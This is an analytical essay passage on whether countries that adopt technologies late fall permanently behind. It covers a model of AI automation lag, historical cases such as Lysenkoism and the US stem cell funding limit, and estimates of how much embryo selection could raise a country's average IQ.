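In a 1952 essay, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic explanation of how latecomers can grow so quickly. He argued that a backward country can borrow the technology its predecessors spent generations developing. It can skip the early, inefficient versions and build the newest kind of steelworks. The further behind it is, the more it can borrow, and the faster it can grow once it starts. By his estimate, Russian industry grew by about 8% a year in the 1890s.

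A backward country usually lacks much of what the leaders had when they industrialised, such as private savings and experienced entrepreneurs. Gerschenkron thought that successful latecomers found substitutes. In Germany, large banks financed and supervised industry. In Russia, which had less capital and little trust in business, the state raised taxes and paid for railways. Russia also had to abolish serfdom first, which it did only in 1861. In his account, backwardness creates a growing tension between what a country could have and what it has, and nothing guarantees that the country will resolve it.

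Latecomers have fared differently, according to Maddison's figures. Japan's income per person grew by about 8% a year between 1950 and 1973, twice as fast as Western Europe's. In the rest of Asia, income per person fell from 14% of the Western European level in 1950 to 11% in 1973, then rose to 19% by 2003. Africa's fell from 19% to 8% between 1950 and 2003. In 1950, Africa and most of Asia had more foreign technology to adopt than Japan did, so being behind can't by itself explain who caught up.

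The successful countries also had something harder to define, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called "social capability". He meant mainly education and the institutions that let firms organise and finance themselves. Cotton mills show why this matters, because poor countries could buy the frontier technology but got far less out of it. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that around 1910 one mill worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan, although the mills used similar machines. Japan, which began importing foreign technology after 1868, later overcame this handicap and by the mid-1930s was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain.

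"Social capability" has the same weakness as Ding's "skill infrastructure", because it is easiest to recognise after a country has succeeded. But it suggests that a rich country with good schools and working courts would have a better chance of recovering from a late start than the average latecomer in the historical data. Most of those latecomers fell behind for reasons other than rejecting a technology they were otherwise ready to use.

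### Who uses AI so far?

AI, a general-purpose technology, has spread almost everywhere with close to no adoption lag. The United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at its launch in November 2022, but about 25% a month later and around 20% after that, according to Fink and colleagues. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million monthly users.

Use is much less equal. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but accounted for 20% of ChatGPT's traffic, so the average American used it about five times as much as the average person worldwide. ChatGDP cites an International Monetary Fund paper that used activity on Windows devices and also found that poor countries lag in their use of language models. Windows data probably exaggerate the gap, because many people in poor countries go online only by phone.

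Neither measure shows whether people are using AI to produce anything. ChatGDP describes a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. A bank that automates its back office may generate little more traffic than a few teenagers who use AI heavily, but it will do much more for national income. If AI follows the pattern of the past two centuries, the important gap will be in productive uses like the bank's, and so far there is little good data on them.

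### A model of catching up in AI

In 2026 ChatGDP published a model of what such a gap could cost. The author makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, and the model also appears on the website of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It assumes that AI and robots eventually automate nearly all work, and projects what happens to countries that automate later than the leaders.

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Output is

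Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. Spreading K machines over f of the tasks gives K / f machines for each task, and the same goes for workers and the remaining tasks.

As machines do a larger share of tasks (f), growth depends less on the supply of workers. Suppose a country doubles its machines while its workforce stays the same. If machines do 40% of the tasks, output rises by about 32%, because the same number of workers must still do the other 60%. If machines do 90%, output rises by about 87%. If they do all the tasks, output doubles, and the country can use the extra output to build still more machines.

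In the leading countries, automation (f) follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up as AI improves, and slowing again when only the hardest tasks are left. The author's central guess is that this takes 15 years. It would take about five if the whole economy changed as fast as software, and 30 if AI spread more like electric motors, which took 40 years to take over American factories. Growth then reaches 18% a year, a figure from earlier theoretical work on fully automated economies.

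Poorer countries follow the same curve D years later. The author gives four reasons for the delay:

- Rich countries have more office work, which AI can automate first, whereas Mali depends heavily on farming and mining.
- Robots are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates.
- Low wages make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker on $65,000 in Seattle, but not one on $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.
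- Robots need reliable electricity, good internet connections and skilled managers.

The formula leaves out the kind of work a country does and turns the rest into a single cost disadvantage. A task switches to machines when they become cheaper than people, so a country where machines cost more relative to labour has to wait for their price to fall further. The wait is the time machines take to halve in cost, multiplied by the number of halvings needed:

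D = halving time × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If a country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times less favourable and machines halve in cost every three years, the disadvantage falls to five times after three years, 2.5 times after six and 1.25 times after nine. It disappears after about ten years, because machine costs must halve about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to fall tenfold. If they halved every year, the lag would be only a little over three years.

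The author's central guess for D is also ten years, though it is based mainly on history. Poor countries got computers and mobile phones six to eight years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

Under these assumptions, average income in the developing world outside China after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. Each year cut from the lag is worth an estimated $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output. Developing countries still become much richer than they are now, so their loss is the extra income they would have gained without the lag.

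The loss is large because growth is extraordinarily fast, even though the delay is of ordinary length. The table shows the income of a country that follows the leader's path exactly, but later, as a share of the leader's income.

| Delay | Leader grows 2% a year | Leader grows 5% a year | Leader grows 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 94% | 86% | 61% |
| 10 years | 82% | 61% | 19% |
| 20 years | 67% | 38% | 4% |

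Being ten years late causes a moderate loss at the growth rates of the past century, but at 18% a year the loss is as large as the gap between a rich country and a middle-income one. The model's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on how fast AI makes the leading countries grow as on how slowly the others adopt it.

### Objections to the model

Most economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to consider a scenario of rapid progress, they forecast growth of about 5% a year in 2050. The author replies that these forecasts do not assume full automation, and that over the past five years people who expected a lot from AI have been more accurate than the sceptics. Both points are reasonable, but they do not make 18% likely. The result is best read as the cost of delay if AI turns out to be at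 least as important as its strongest believers think.

The model also assumes that robots can cook, build and farm nearly as well as people. If they can't, poor countries could specialise in physical work and sell the results to rich countries that had automated their office work. The author concedes that the main point would then become "much less important".

AI might also help poor countries catch up. A Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers might use an AI model instead, which would remove one of the barriers that kept poor countries from using earlier technologies well. ChatGDP presents this as a reason for hope but doubts that it can make up for expensive machines and unreliable power. That doubt is probably justified for heavy industry. It seems less clearly justified for medicine, teaching and government, where shortages of expertise are a large part of the problem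 and the machines needed are fairly cheap.

Rasmus Andersen, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks the model is too optimistic. Many poor countries never completed the leaders' curve, even after a delay, and parts of the world still lack reliable electricity. Most of the few that caught up began by using low wages to make goods for export, then invested the profits in machinery. If robots take over that work, AI could remove this route. The model's author agrees that a permanent shortfall is possible and says it would only strengthen the case for speeding up adoption.

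Another objection is that the gap might not last. If growth after the transition comes mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy, poor countries could catch up quickly. The author replies that the gains during the transition come from machines, which somebody has to pay for and ship. Even a temporary gap would leave billions of people for years with much lower incomes than they could have had.

The model is less informative about a rich country that rejects AI, the case that worries Istvan and Karp. Such a country would have high wages, plenty of capital and good infrastructure, so it would be delayed mainly by the law rather than by costs. If it lifted the ban after ten years, its firms would have good reason to automate at once, with cheaper and better machines than the leaders had started with. In the model's terms, f could jump to the leaders' level almost immediately. K could not, because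 the leaders would have spent ten years using machines to build more machines. How quickly the country recovered would depend on whether it could import those machines or borrow to build its own, and so partly on whether the leaders would sell and lend to it.

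## Have government strategies made countries fall behind before?

Governments have made some famously bad decisions about technology, and several of their countries then fell behind, but that does not prove the decisions were the cause. A country whose government bans a science or backs the wrong technology may also be poor, badly run or at war, and any of these could hold it back whatever its strategy. Isolating the effect of a strategy requires estimating what would have happened without that strategy (the counterfactual).

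Nobody can randomly assign strategies to identical countries, but the division of Germany came unusually close. East and West Germany started with the same language and similar schools, and by 1989 the East was much poorer and well behind in computers. But their whole economic systems differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of technology strategy in particular.

Narrower decisions are easier to study because researchers can compare the country with others that chose differently, or compare the restricted field with one in the same country that the policy left alone. It also helps if the decision came as a surprise, because governments often turn against a technology that is already declining, and in those cases the policy may be a result of the decline rather than the cause.

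### Japan's isolation

In the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, forbade their subjects to travel abroad and expelled most Europeans, largely because they feared Christianity. Dutch merchants could stay, but they soon had to live on a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Japan also continued some trade with China and Korea. The shoguns banned large ocean-going ships and, until 1720, most Western books.

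Isolation probably did Japan little harm at first, because the leading technology was advancing slowly, but it did much more once Europe began to industrialise. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four American warships, two of them powered by steam, Japan had no steamships or railways and no navy that could resist him. He returned with a larger fleet in 1854, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports. Under further treaties in 1858, Western residents answered only to their own consuls' courts, and Japan lost the right to set its own tariffs.

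Countries that had stayed open did little better than Japan. The Ottoman Empire had traded with Europe for centuries, and it too had special courts for foreigners and tariffs that it could not freely change. Siam, now Thailand, signed a similar treaty with Britain in 1855. Hardly any country outside Europe and North America had industrialised by then, so Japan would probably have been behind even if it had stayed open, though perhaps by less.

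The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown used Japan's sudden opening to estimate that trade would have raised its income by at most 8% or 9% in the last years of its isolation. Their estimate covers only the gains from exchanging goods, not whatever Japanese craftsmen might have learned from two centuries of contact with foreign craftsmen, which could well have mattered more.

Japan recovered faster than most countries in its position, partly because its isolation had never been complete. Scholars had studied Dutch books on medicine, astronomy and gunnery, and in 1850 the domain of Saga used one of them to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. After 1868 a new government sent students abroad and hired thousands of foreign experts. In 1872 Japan opened its first railway, 42 years after the line between Liverpool and Manchester.

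Even so, the consequences continued long after the policy ended. The foreign courts closed only in 1899, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. By Angus Maddison's estimates, its income per person in 1870 was a little over a third of Western Europe's, and it took another century to close that gap.

### The Soviet ban on genetics

The Soviet Union chose to abandon genetics, a science in which it was doing well. In the 1920s Soviet geneticists had a strong reputation abroad, and foreign scientists came to work with them. The best known, Nikolai Vavilov, visited about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the state destroyed the field in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed.

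Lysenko first became known for vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed this would greatly increase yields. Plant breeders advised careful testing, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to start using it at once. Lysenko also promised new crop varieties in two or three years, when geneticists were promising them in four or five. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure, and this explanation appealed to Stalin.

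Between 1936 and 1938 the regime shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet agricultural academy. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Some biologists still kept teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until August 1948, when a week-long meeting of the academy condemned genetics as a false and unpatriotic science. Stalin had gone over Lysenko's speech himself. By then Lysenko was promising wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the normal Soviet yield.

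The ban lasted 16 years, during which scientists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and worked out much of the genetic code. It continued after Stalin's death in 1953, and after some 300 scientists signed a letter of protest in 1955, because Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also supported Lysenko. Genetics returned to Soviet classrooms and laboratories only after Khrushchev lost power in 1964. By then, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, the ban had interrupted the passing of knowledge and scientific values from one generation to the next. Open criticism of Lysenko remained risky until the mid-1980s.

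Nobody has measured precisely how far Soviet genetics fell behind, but Soviet physics is a useful comparison. Physicists lived under the same dictatorship, in the same war-damaged country, and they built a hydrogen bomb, launched the first satellite and won Nobel Prizes. Officials had planned an ideological campaign against physics too, but dropped it in 1949, probably because they needed nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because physics also got far more money, but it is still hard to blame the collapse of genetics on poverty or war. This is the clearest of the historical cases in which a government's decision set a country back.

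The case is weaker for agriculture, where people often blame Lysenko for hunger. The famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed about six million people, came long before the ban on genetics. Its main causes were the seizure of grain and the forced merger of peasant farms. Lysenko did harm, but he rose partly because Soviet farming was already in crisis and Soviet leaders wanted fast, dramatic gains.

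### Two bets on computers

A government can also support a technology generously but choose the wrong version of it. The usual Soviet example is the decision to copy IBM. In the late 1960s, Soviet factories were making many different computers, most of which could not run each other's programs. The best, the BESM-6, was a respectable original design. But in 1969 the government decided that it and its Eastern European allies would copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines, so that they could use the huge stock of software already written for it.

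The first copies came out in 1972, seven years after IBM began delivering the originals and two years after it announced their successor. Copying could hardly begin before the originals existed, so the strategy more or less guaranteed a lag. It also took engineers away from work on Soviet designs. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the strategy the greatest American victory in the Cold War.

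Dijkstra's verdict is too harsh on the decision itself, because Japanese companies made a similar decision and prospered. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers that could run IBM's software, and in 1979 Fujitsu overtook IBM in sales within Japan. Fujitsu had worked closely with Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the System/360, who had left IBM to start his own company. It could also buy foreign equipment and had to compete for customers. Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips, faced Western restrictions on what they could import, and supplied customers who took whatever the planners allocated. A Soviet industry that stuck to its own designs would have had the same problems and much less software.

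Soviet computing never caught up with the West. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian firms and universities could buy Western personal computers, which in a sense ended the lag.

In 1982, Japan's industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project to move ahead of IBM instead of following it. The ministry wanted a new kind of computer that would reason by logic, run many calculations in parallel and eventually understand ordinary language. The government spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on the project over ten years. The researchers built working parallel machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the special hardware offered little advantage. In 1992, the ministry gave the software away.

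The Japanese project alarmed foreign governments, although the threat they feared never materialised. Partly in response, the United States began a military computing programme in 1983, with plans to spend about $1 billion, and Britain started a computing programme of its own.

Japan fell behind the United States in computing in the 1990s, but the Fifth Generation project can't explain much of that. The project cost about $40 million a year in an economy worth more than $1 trillion, and Japanese companies kept making conventional computers while it ran. Jeffrey Ding's explanation, that Japanese businesses were slow to adopt computers, is much more plausible. A failed project of this size mostly wastes money and the time of some good researchers.

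### The American limit on stem cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which a team at the University of Wisconsin had first isolated in 1998. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to study and treat many diseases. But obtaining them meant destroying human embryos.

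Bush's policy limited federal funding for research on cell lines, which are stocks of cells that keep renewing themselves in the laboratory. Scientists could use federal grants to study lines that already existed, but not to create new ones or study any created later. Private donors, companies and state governments could still fund any of this work.

The limit was tighter in practice than it sounds. Most of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them unsuitable for treating patients. Laboratories that used private money to work on new lines also had to keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded. Fred Gage, a San Diego researcher, complained in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* about the time this took and said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field".

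Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate how far the policy set American research back, since scientists who build on a discovery normally cite the papers that announced it. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had compiled just before the decision. They counted the later papers that cited each one, year by year until 2007, and recorded whether each citing paper's main contact author worked in the United States.

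They needed a similar field that the policy had not touched, and chose RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. American scientists had pioneered both it and human embryonic stem cell research in 1998. The two fields seemed about equally important in 2001, and before that year Americans wrote a similar share of the follow-up papers in each. RNA interference also used quite different methods, so scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could not easily move into it. Many could have switched to adult or animal stem cells, which would have distorted a comparison with that research.

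Suppose, using invented numbers, that before 2001 American and foreign scientists each published 100 follow-up papers a year in each field. A few years later, Americans publish 120 stem cell papers a year and foreigners 200, so American output is 60% of foreign output. If the two groups are still equal in RNA interference, the American shortfall in stem cells is 40%, even though Americans are publishing more than before. If American output in RNA interference has slipped to 90% of foreign output, some of the decline in stem cells relative to foreign output reflects the general spread of science around the world. The shortfall from the policy is then only a third, because 60% is two-thirds of 90%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Furman and colleagues applied it with a statistical model that also allowed for the age and popularity of each founding paper.

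American follow-up research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and about 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. It then began to recover, and the shortfall averaged 29% between 2004 and 2007. By 2007, American output was no longer distinguishable from foreign output after adjusting for the comparison field.

The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. The richest universities could raise private money and build separate laboratories. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

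The decision in August 2001 can hardly have halved that year's output, because a paper usually takes six months to a year from the start of a project to publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election of 2000, when the new administration froze grant applications that the previous one had invited. That is possible, but the election was not decided until December, which left little time for it to affect papers published in 2001. Some of the fall that year may have had other causes, which may also have affected the following years.

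The estimate also measures American research relative to foreign research, so it would rise if other countries did more, even if the United States did no less. Some countries did do more, and scientists in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to distinguish themselves. This relative loss is the right measure for a government that fears falling behind, but it does not show how much research the United States itself gave up.

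### Did the United States fall behind at all?

Other researchers studied the same policy and found no overall loss. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Americans accounted for 34% of the authorship, the same as their share in RNA interference research and slightly more than their share in other stem cell research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no decline in the American contribution over time.

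The disagreement is partly about what to count. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, mention an earlier suggestion that American research seems to decline when counted by papers citing the Wisconsin discovery, but not when counted by papers that create or use the cells. Vakili and colleagues acknowledge that American research lagged at first, but this would barely affect a total for the whole decade, because the field published only 42 papers in its first five years.

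Moon and Cho found that the policy did the most damage to the work it directly restricted. The American share of research on creating new cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while the American share of research on how the cells develop into other types rose from 25% to 32%. The figures for new cell lines are shaky because, judging from the percentages, they probably come from about two entries out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second, with each paper counted once for every country involved.

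Researchers also disagree about what brought American research back. Vakili and colleagues give much of the credit to state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007. But Furman and colleagues found that the recovery began in 2004, and New Jersey paid out the first state research grant in December 2005. State money can't have started the recovery, though it probably helped to sustain it. From about 2007, publications grew quickly in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did.

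Vakili and colleagues compared ten countries with tight restrictions, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, with 34 that were more permissive. The restrictive group produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells, while the permissive group produced 37% and 54%. Many of the restrictive countries outlawed some of the work, so private donors could not fund it instead. Countries where people dislike a technology may also have fewer scientists who want to work on it, but the gap is large enough that legal restrictions probably matter more than limits on public funding.

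Japan's restrictions did not keep it behind for long in stem cell research as a whole. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. Yamanaka had been looking for a method that didn't use embryos, so ethical objections to embryonic stem cell research may have helped to produce this one.

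President Barack Obama lifted the American limit in March 2009, but the argument has continued. In January 2026 NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines while it considered whether researchers still needed them (NIH 2026). Researchers could still use the 503 lines already approved. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected that the work remained essential. The pause will probably matter less than Bush's limit did, because alternatives now exist and NIH had not approved a new line since December 2023.

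The evidence suggests that the 2001 policy caused a setback of three to six years, concentrated in one part of the field and in less wealthy institutions. These studies count papers, and nobody has shown that the policy delayed new treatments for Americans.

### Taiwan's bet on semiconductors

Taiwan's government took a risk on chipmaking and succeeded. In the early 1970s the island assembled electronics for foreign companies but could not make chips from scratch. The government set up a public research institute, and in 1976 it bought a licence for chip technology from the American company RCA. The technology was no longer the most advanced, but the deal included training, so the institute sent several dozen engineers to RCA's plants. By late 1977 they were running a pilot factory in Taiwan, and it soon produced a higher share of working chips than RCA's own factories.

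In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run the institute. Two years later he founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make only chips that other companies had designed. The government supplied about 48% of the money and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. TSMC reached the frontier of manufacturing around 2018, more than forty years after the RCA agreement, and now makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

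Government support clearly helped Taiwan. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest in TSMC, and officials had to press reluctant local businessmen to do so. Without public money, the company would probably not have existed in 1987. But Taiwan had other advantages, including good technical schools and many engineers working in America who were willing to come home. Government support also did not guarantee success, even in Taiwan. The same institute developed memory-chip technology, but the company that the government created to make the chips had abandoned that business by about 2000. South Korea succeeded in memory chips through large private conglomerates, with a good deal of state help.

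### Why some setbacks lasted longer than others

The five setbacks differ in whether people and ideas could still cross borders, whether anyone else could pay for the work, and how easily the country could change course.

| Case | Movement of people and ideas | Other sources of money | How long the policy lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's isolation | Very little, mainly through Nagasaki | A few regional lords | About 215 years, until American warships came |
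| Soviet ban on genetics | Very little | None | 16 years, until Khrushchev fell |
| Soviet copying of IBM | Designs could enter, but experts and equipment mostly could not | None | About 20 years, until the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Fifth Generation project | Free | Large private companies | 10 years, as planned |
| American stem cell limit | Free | Donors, companies and states | Seven and a half years, until a new president lifted it |

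The two open societies had the short setbacks, and both had all three advantages, so five cases are too few to show which advantage mattered most. The details still offer some clues.

The movement of people seems especially important. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) says that much scientific knowledge is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down and usually passed on in person. Soviet engineers had IBM's machines and manuals to study, while Fujitsu had help from the machines' designer. Taiwan's engineers learned chipmaking on RCA's factory floor. American stem cell scientists could work with colleagues in Britain or Israel while their own government refused to pay. A country that restricts a technology but lets its scientists work on it abroad may therefore lose much less than one that also keeps them from working on it abroad, at least if they eventually come back.

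Outside money helps only when the law allows people to use it and the work is fairly cheap. Donors and states could match the roughly $24 million that the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, but they could not have replaced the budget for a space programme. Private money would likewise be a poor substitute for public funding in a field that needed tens of billions of dollars, unless investors expected a profit.

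Whether a country can reverse a policy depends partly on its politics. Bush's critics could say openly that he was wrong, raise money to get around his policy, and vote for someone else. Lysenko's critics risked prison, so his failures did not discredit him. A fixed end date also helped Japan, because the ministry could let the Fifth Generation project expire without having to admit that the project had failed.

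But a government can repeal a law much faster than it can undo the consequences. In 1964, Soviet universities had few people left who could teach modern genetics, and Japan remained bound by the treaties for half a century after opening its ports. Even a brief policy can cause permanent losses, such as the deaths that occurred while South Africa's government delayed HIV drugs.

These cases probably exaggerate how much governments matter, because historians remember disastrous strategies better than those that made no difference. Even so, the Soviet ban on genetics and the American limit on stem cell funding support the premise that government strategy can decide which countries get a technology in time. The evidence is strongest for closed countries and outright bans. No country in the five cases fell behind because its safety rules were too strict, so the cases give little reason to cut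 regulation in order to race.

In ChatGDP's model of full automation, the leader grows at 18% a year, so a country six years behind would be 63% poorer than the leader. If the frontier moved that fast, a mistake like the American one on stem cells could do serious economic damage, even if the country corrected it just as quickly.

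## Would falling behind in genetic engineering weaken a country?

Istvan thought America would lose far more by refusing to edit its children's genes than it had lost through the limit on stem cell funding. Official warnings about biotechnology often mix this fear with largely unrelated ones. In one sentence of *Biopower*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned of biological surveillance without consent, reckless weapons programmes and a race for advantage through "population-wide genetic modification".

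Heritable editing, embryo selection and the biotechnology industry are three different things. Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA, so the child carries the change and can pass it on. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and tests their genes without changing them. The parents then choose one, perhaps because it has a low risk of disease or a high genetic score for intelligence. The biotechnology industry uses living cells and knowledge about them to make drugs, seeds and chemicals. Almost none of its work involves altering or choosing children, so a country could ban heritable editing and embryo selection and still have the best drug companies in the world.

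### The biotechnology commission's case

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology gave the United States three years to act because it thought China was rapidly becoming dominant in biotechnology. It set out most of its evidence in the chapter *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' share of new clinical trials | 3% (2013) | 28% (2023) |
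| China's share of world drug output | about 5% (2002) | nearly 25% (2019) |
| China's share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology | 13% (2010) | 60% (2023) |
| America's share of the same papers | 45% (2010) | 7% (2023) |
| Deals in which Chinese firms licensed their inventions to others | 15 (2019) | 33 (2023) |

China has clearly caught up fast, even if the citation figures exaggerate this a little because scientists tend to cite their compatriots. But none of these figures implies a deadline in 2028. If anything, they suggest that a country can go from almost nowhere to being among the leaders in about ten years, which is an odd basis for predicting that the United States would never recover if it missed the deadline. The commission also says that the United States has more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel Prize winners than any other country, and capital markets four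 times the size of China's. It describes biotechnology as less concentrated than the chip industry, with important technologies scattered around the world. That should make it harder for one country to shut the others out.

The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years, simpler regulation, a coordinating office in the White House and limits on using certain Chinese suppliers. Its June 2026 follow-up found that China was already carrying out many of the policies the commission had recommended to Washington, according to Lokmat Times' *China outpacing US in biotech race* (2026).

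All the figures in the table are about drugs and research. The commission gives much less evidence about the enhancement of children. It cites the gene-edited babies that a Chinese scientist created in 2018, official talk of "population improvement" and Chinese research on the genetics of intelligence. It then says one can "easily imagine" embryos edited for intelligence, and raises the prospect of genetically enhanced soldiers. Chinese success in running drug trials is little evidence that either is coming.

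### Who would set the rules?

Bill Drexel worries more about who decides which uses of genetic engineering are acceptable than about America becoming poor or weak. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he argues that AI is making it much easier to understand and alter genomes, and that the United States and China will have the most influence over how everyone uses these abilities because they will have them first. He expects a "race to the bottom in ethical standards" if the two governments don't coordinate. He thinks cooperation is unlikely and concludes that America should extend its lead in AI as far as it can.

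Later that year, Drexel developed the genetic part of the argument in *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*. He points out that BGI, a Chinese genomics company with heavy state support, has looked for the genetic basis of IQ and worked with the Chinese army on a prenatal test that millions of women have taken. He thinks China has a clear advantage in genomic data, partly because it collects data abroad while Western privacy laws make large databases hard to build. He also notes that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China do little to hold back AI for genetics, so a lead in chatbots might not bring a lead in genetics.

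China has been first once, when He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, but its example did not become the norm. The Communist Party's newspaper at first praised him. After an international outcry, a court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for "illegal medical practice" and banned him from work on assisted reproduction. China then tightened some of its rules and set up a national ethics committee, though gaps in the law remained, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification. A programme the government wanted might turn out differently.

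America has not been as cautious as Istvan expected. Drexel's examples of companies that screen embryos for complex traits, Orchid Health and Heliospect Genomics, are both American, and Heliospect has offered to screen for intelligence. A race to the bottom would also require governments to believe that holding back would put them at a serious disadvantage, so it matters how much a country could gain from genetic engineering.

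### How much could embryo selection raise intelligence?

Drexel expects embryo selection to matter sooner than designer editing, and he is probably right. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, so editing a handful would achieve little. Selection instead chooses among embryos that already carry different combinations of the parents' variants.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and found that the best of ten embryos would average about 11.5 IQ points more than one picked at random. They concluded that selection alone would probably have a significant but not drastic effect on society over the next 50 years.

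A short formula gives almost the same answer:

Gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × √(r² / 2)

E(n) is how far above average the best of n embryos is likely to be, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). For ten embryos it is 1.54. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score can predict. The formula halves r² because a couple can choose only among their own embryos, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents.

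Around 2018, the best genetic scores predicted roughly 5% of the variation in intelligence. Half of that is 0.025, and its square root is 0.158. Multiplying by 15 gives a spread of 2.37 points in predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. Multiplying that by 1.54 gives a gain of about 3.6 points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos.

Shulman and Bostrom's figure is three times as large because they assumed a spread of 7.5 points, which requires a score that predicts half the variation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern later estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that the common variants such scores rely on explain about 33% of the variation in IQ as researchers usually measure it. This would limit the gain to about nine points, though better IQ tests might raise the limit somewhat.

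Scores have improved since 2018 but are still well below that limit. A reader of the magazine Aporia reported that the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, gives a gain of about seven points for the best of ten embryos. Under the formula, Herasight's score would have to predict about 18% of the variation to produce that gain. The seven-point figure is second-hand and comes from a company with a product to sell, so it is better to treat it as the optimistic end of what is possible today.

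| Share of variation predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (around 2018) | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 18% (implied by Herasight's calculator) | 5.2 points | 6.9 points | 11.3 points |
| 33% (Gwern's limit) | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Parents would usually gain less than the table suggests. Many IVF patients have only a few healthy embryos, and the one they choose may not lead to a birth. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data came from them, so a Chinese programme would need its own data to do as well. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and how they weigh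 intelligence against the risk of disease.

### What would the country gain?

Suppose parents used selection in 10% of births, about four times the share of American babies now born through IVF. The average IQ of children born that year would rise by less than 0.4 points with the 2018 score and by about 0.7 points with the 18% score.

The effect would be greater at the top of the IQ range. Under the same assumptions, and if the parents are otherwise typical, children chosen with the 18% score would be about three times as likely as others to have an IQ above 145. The number of such people born that year would rise by a little under a quarter. That could matter if a country's success depends on a few exceptional scientists, but less so if Jeffrey Ding is right about the value of large numbers of ordinary engineers.

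None of this would help the economy for about twenty years, because the children have to grow up. After that, they would replace older workers slowly. If people work for 45 years, cohorts that include selected children would make up only 10/45 of the workforce ten years after the first cohort starts work. By then, some thirty years after the programme began, the average IQ of the workforce would have risen by about 0.16 points.

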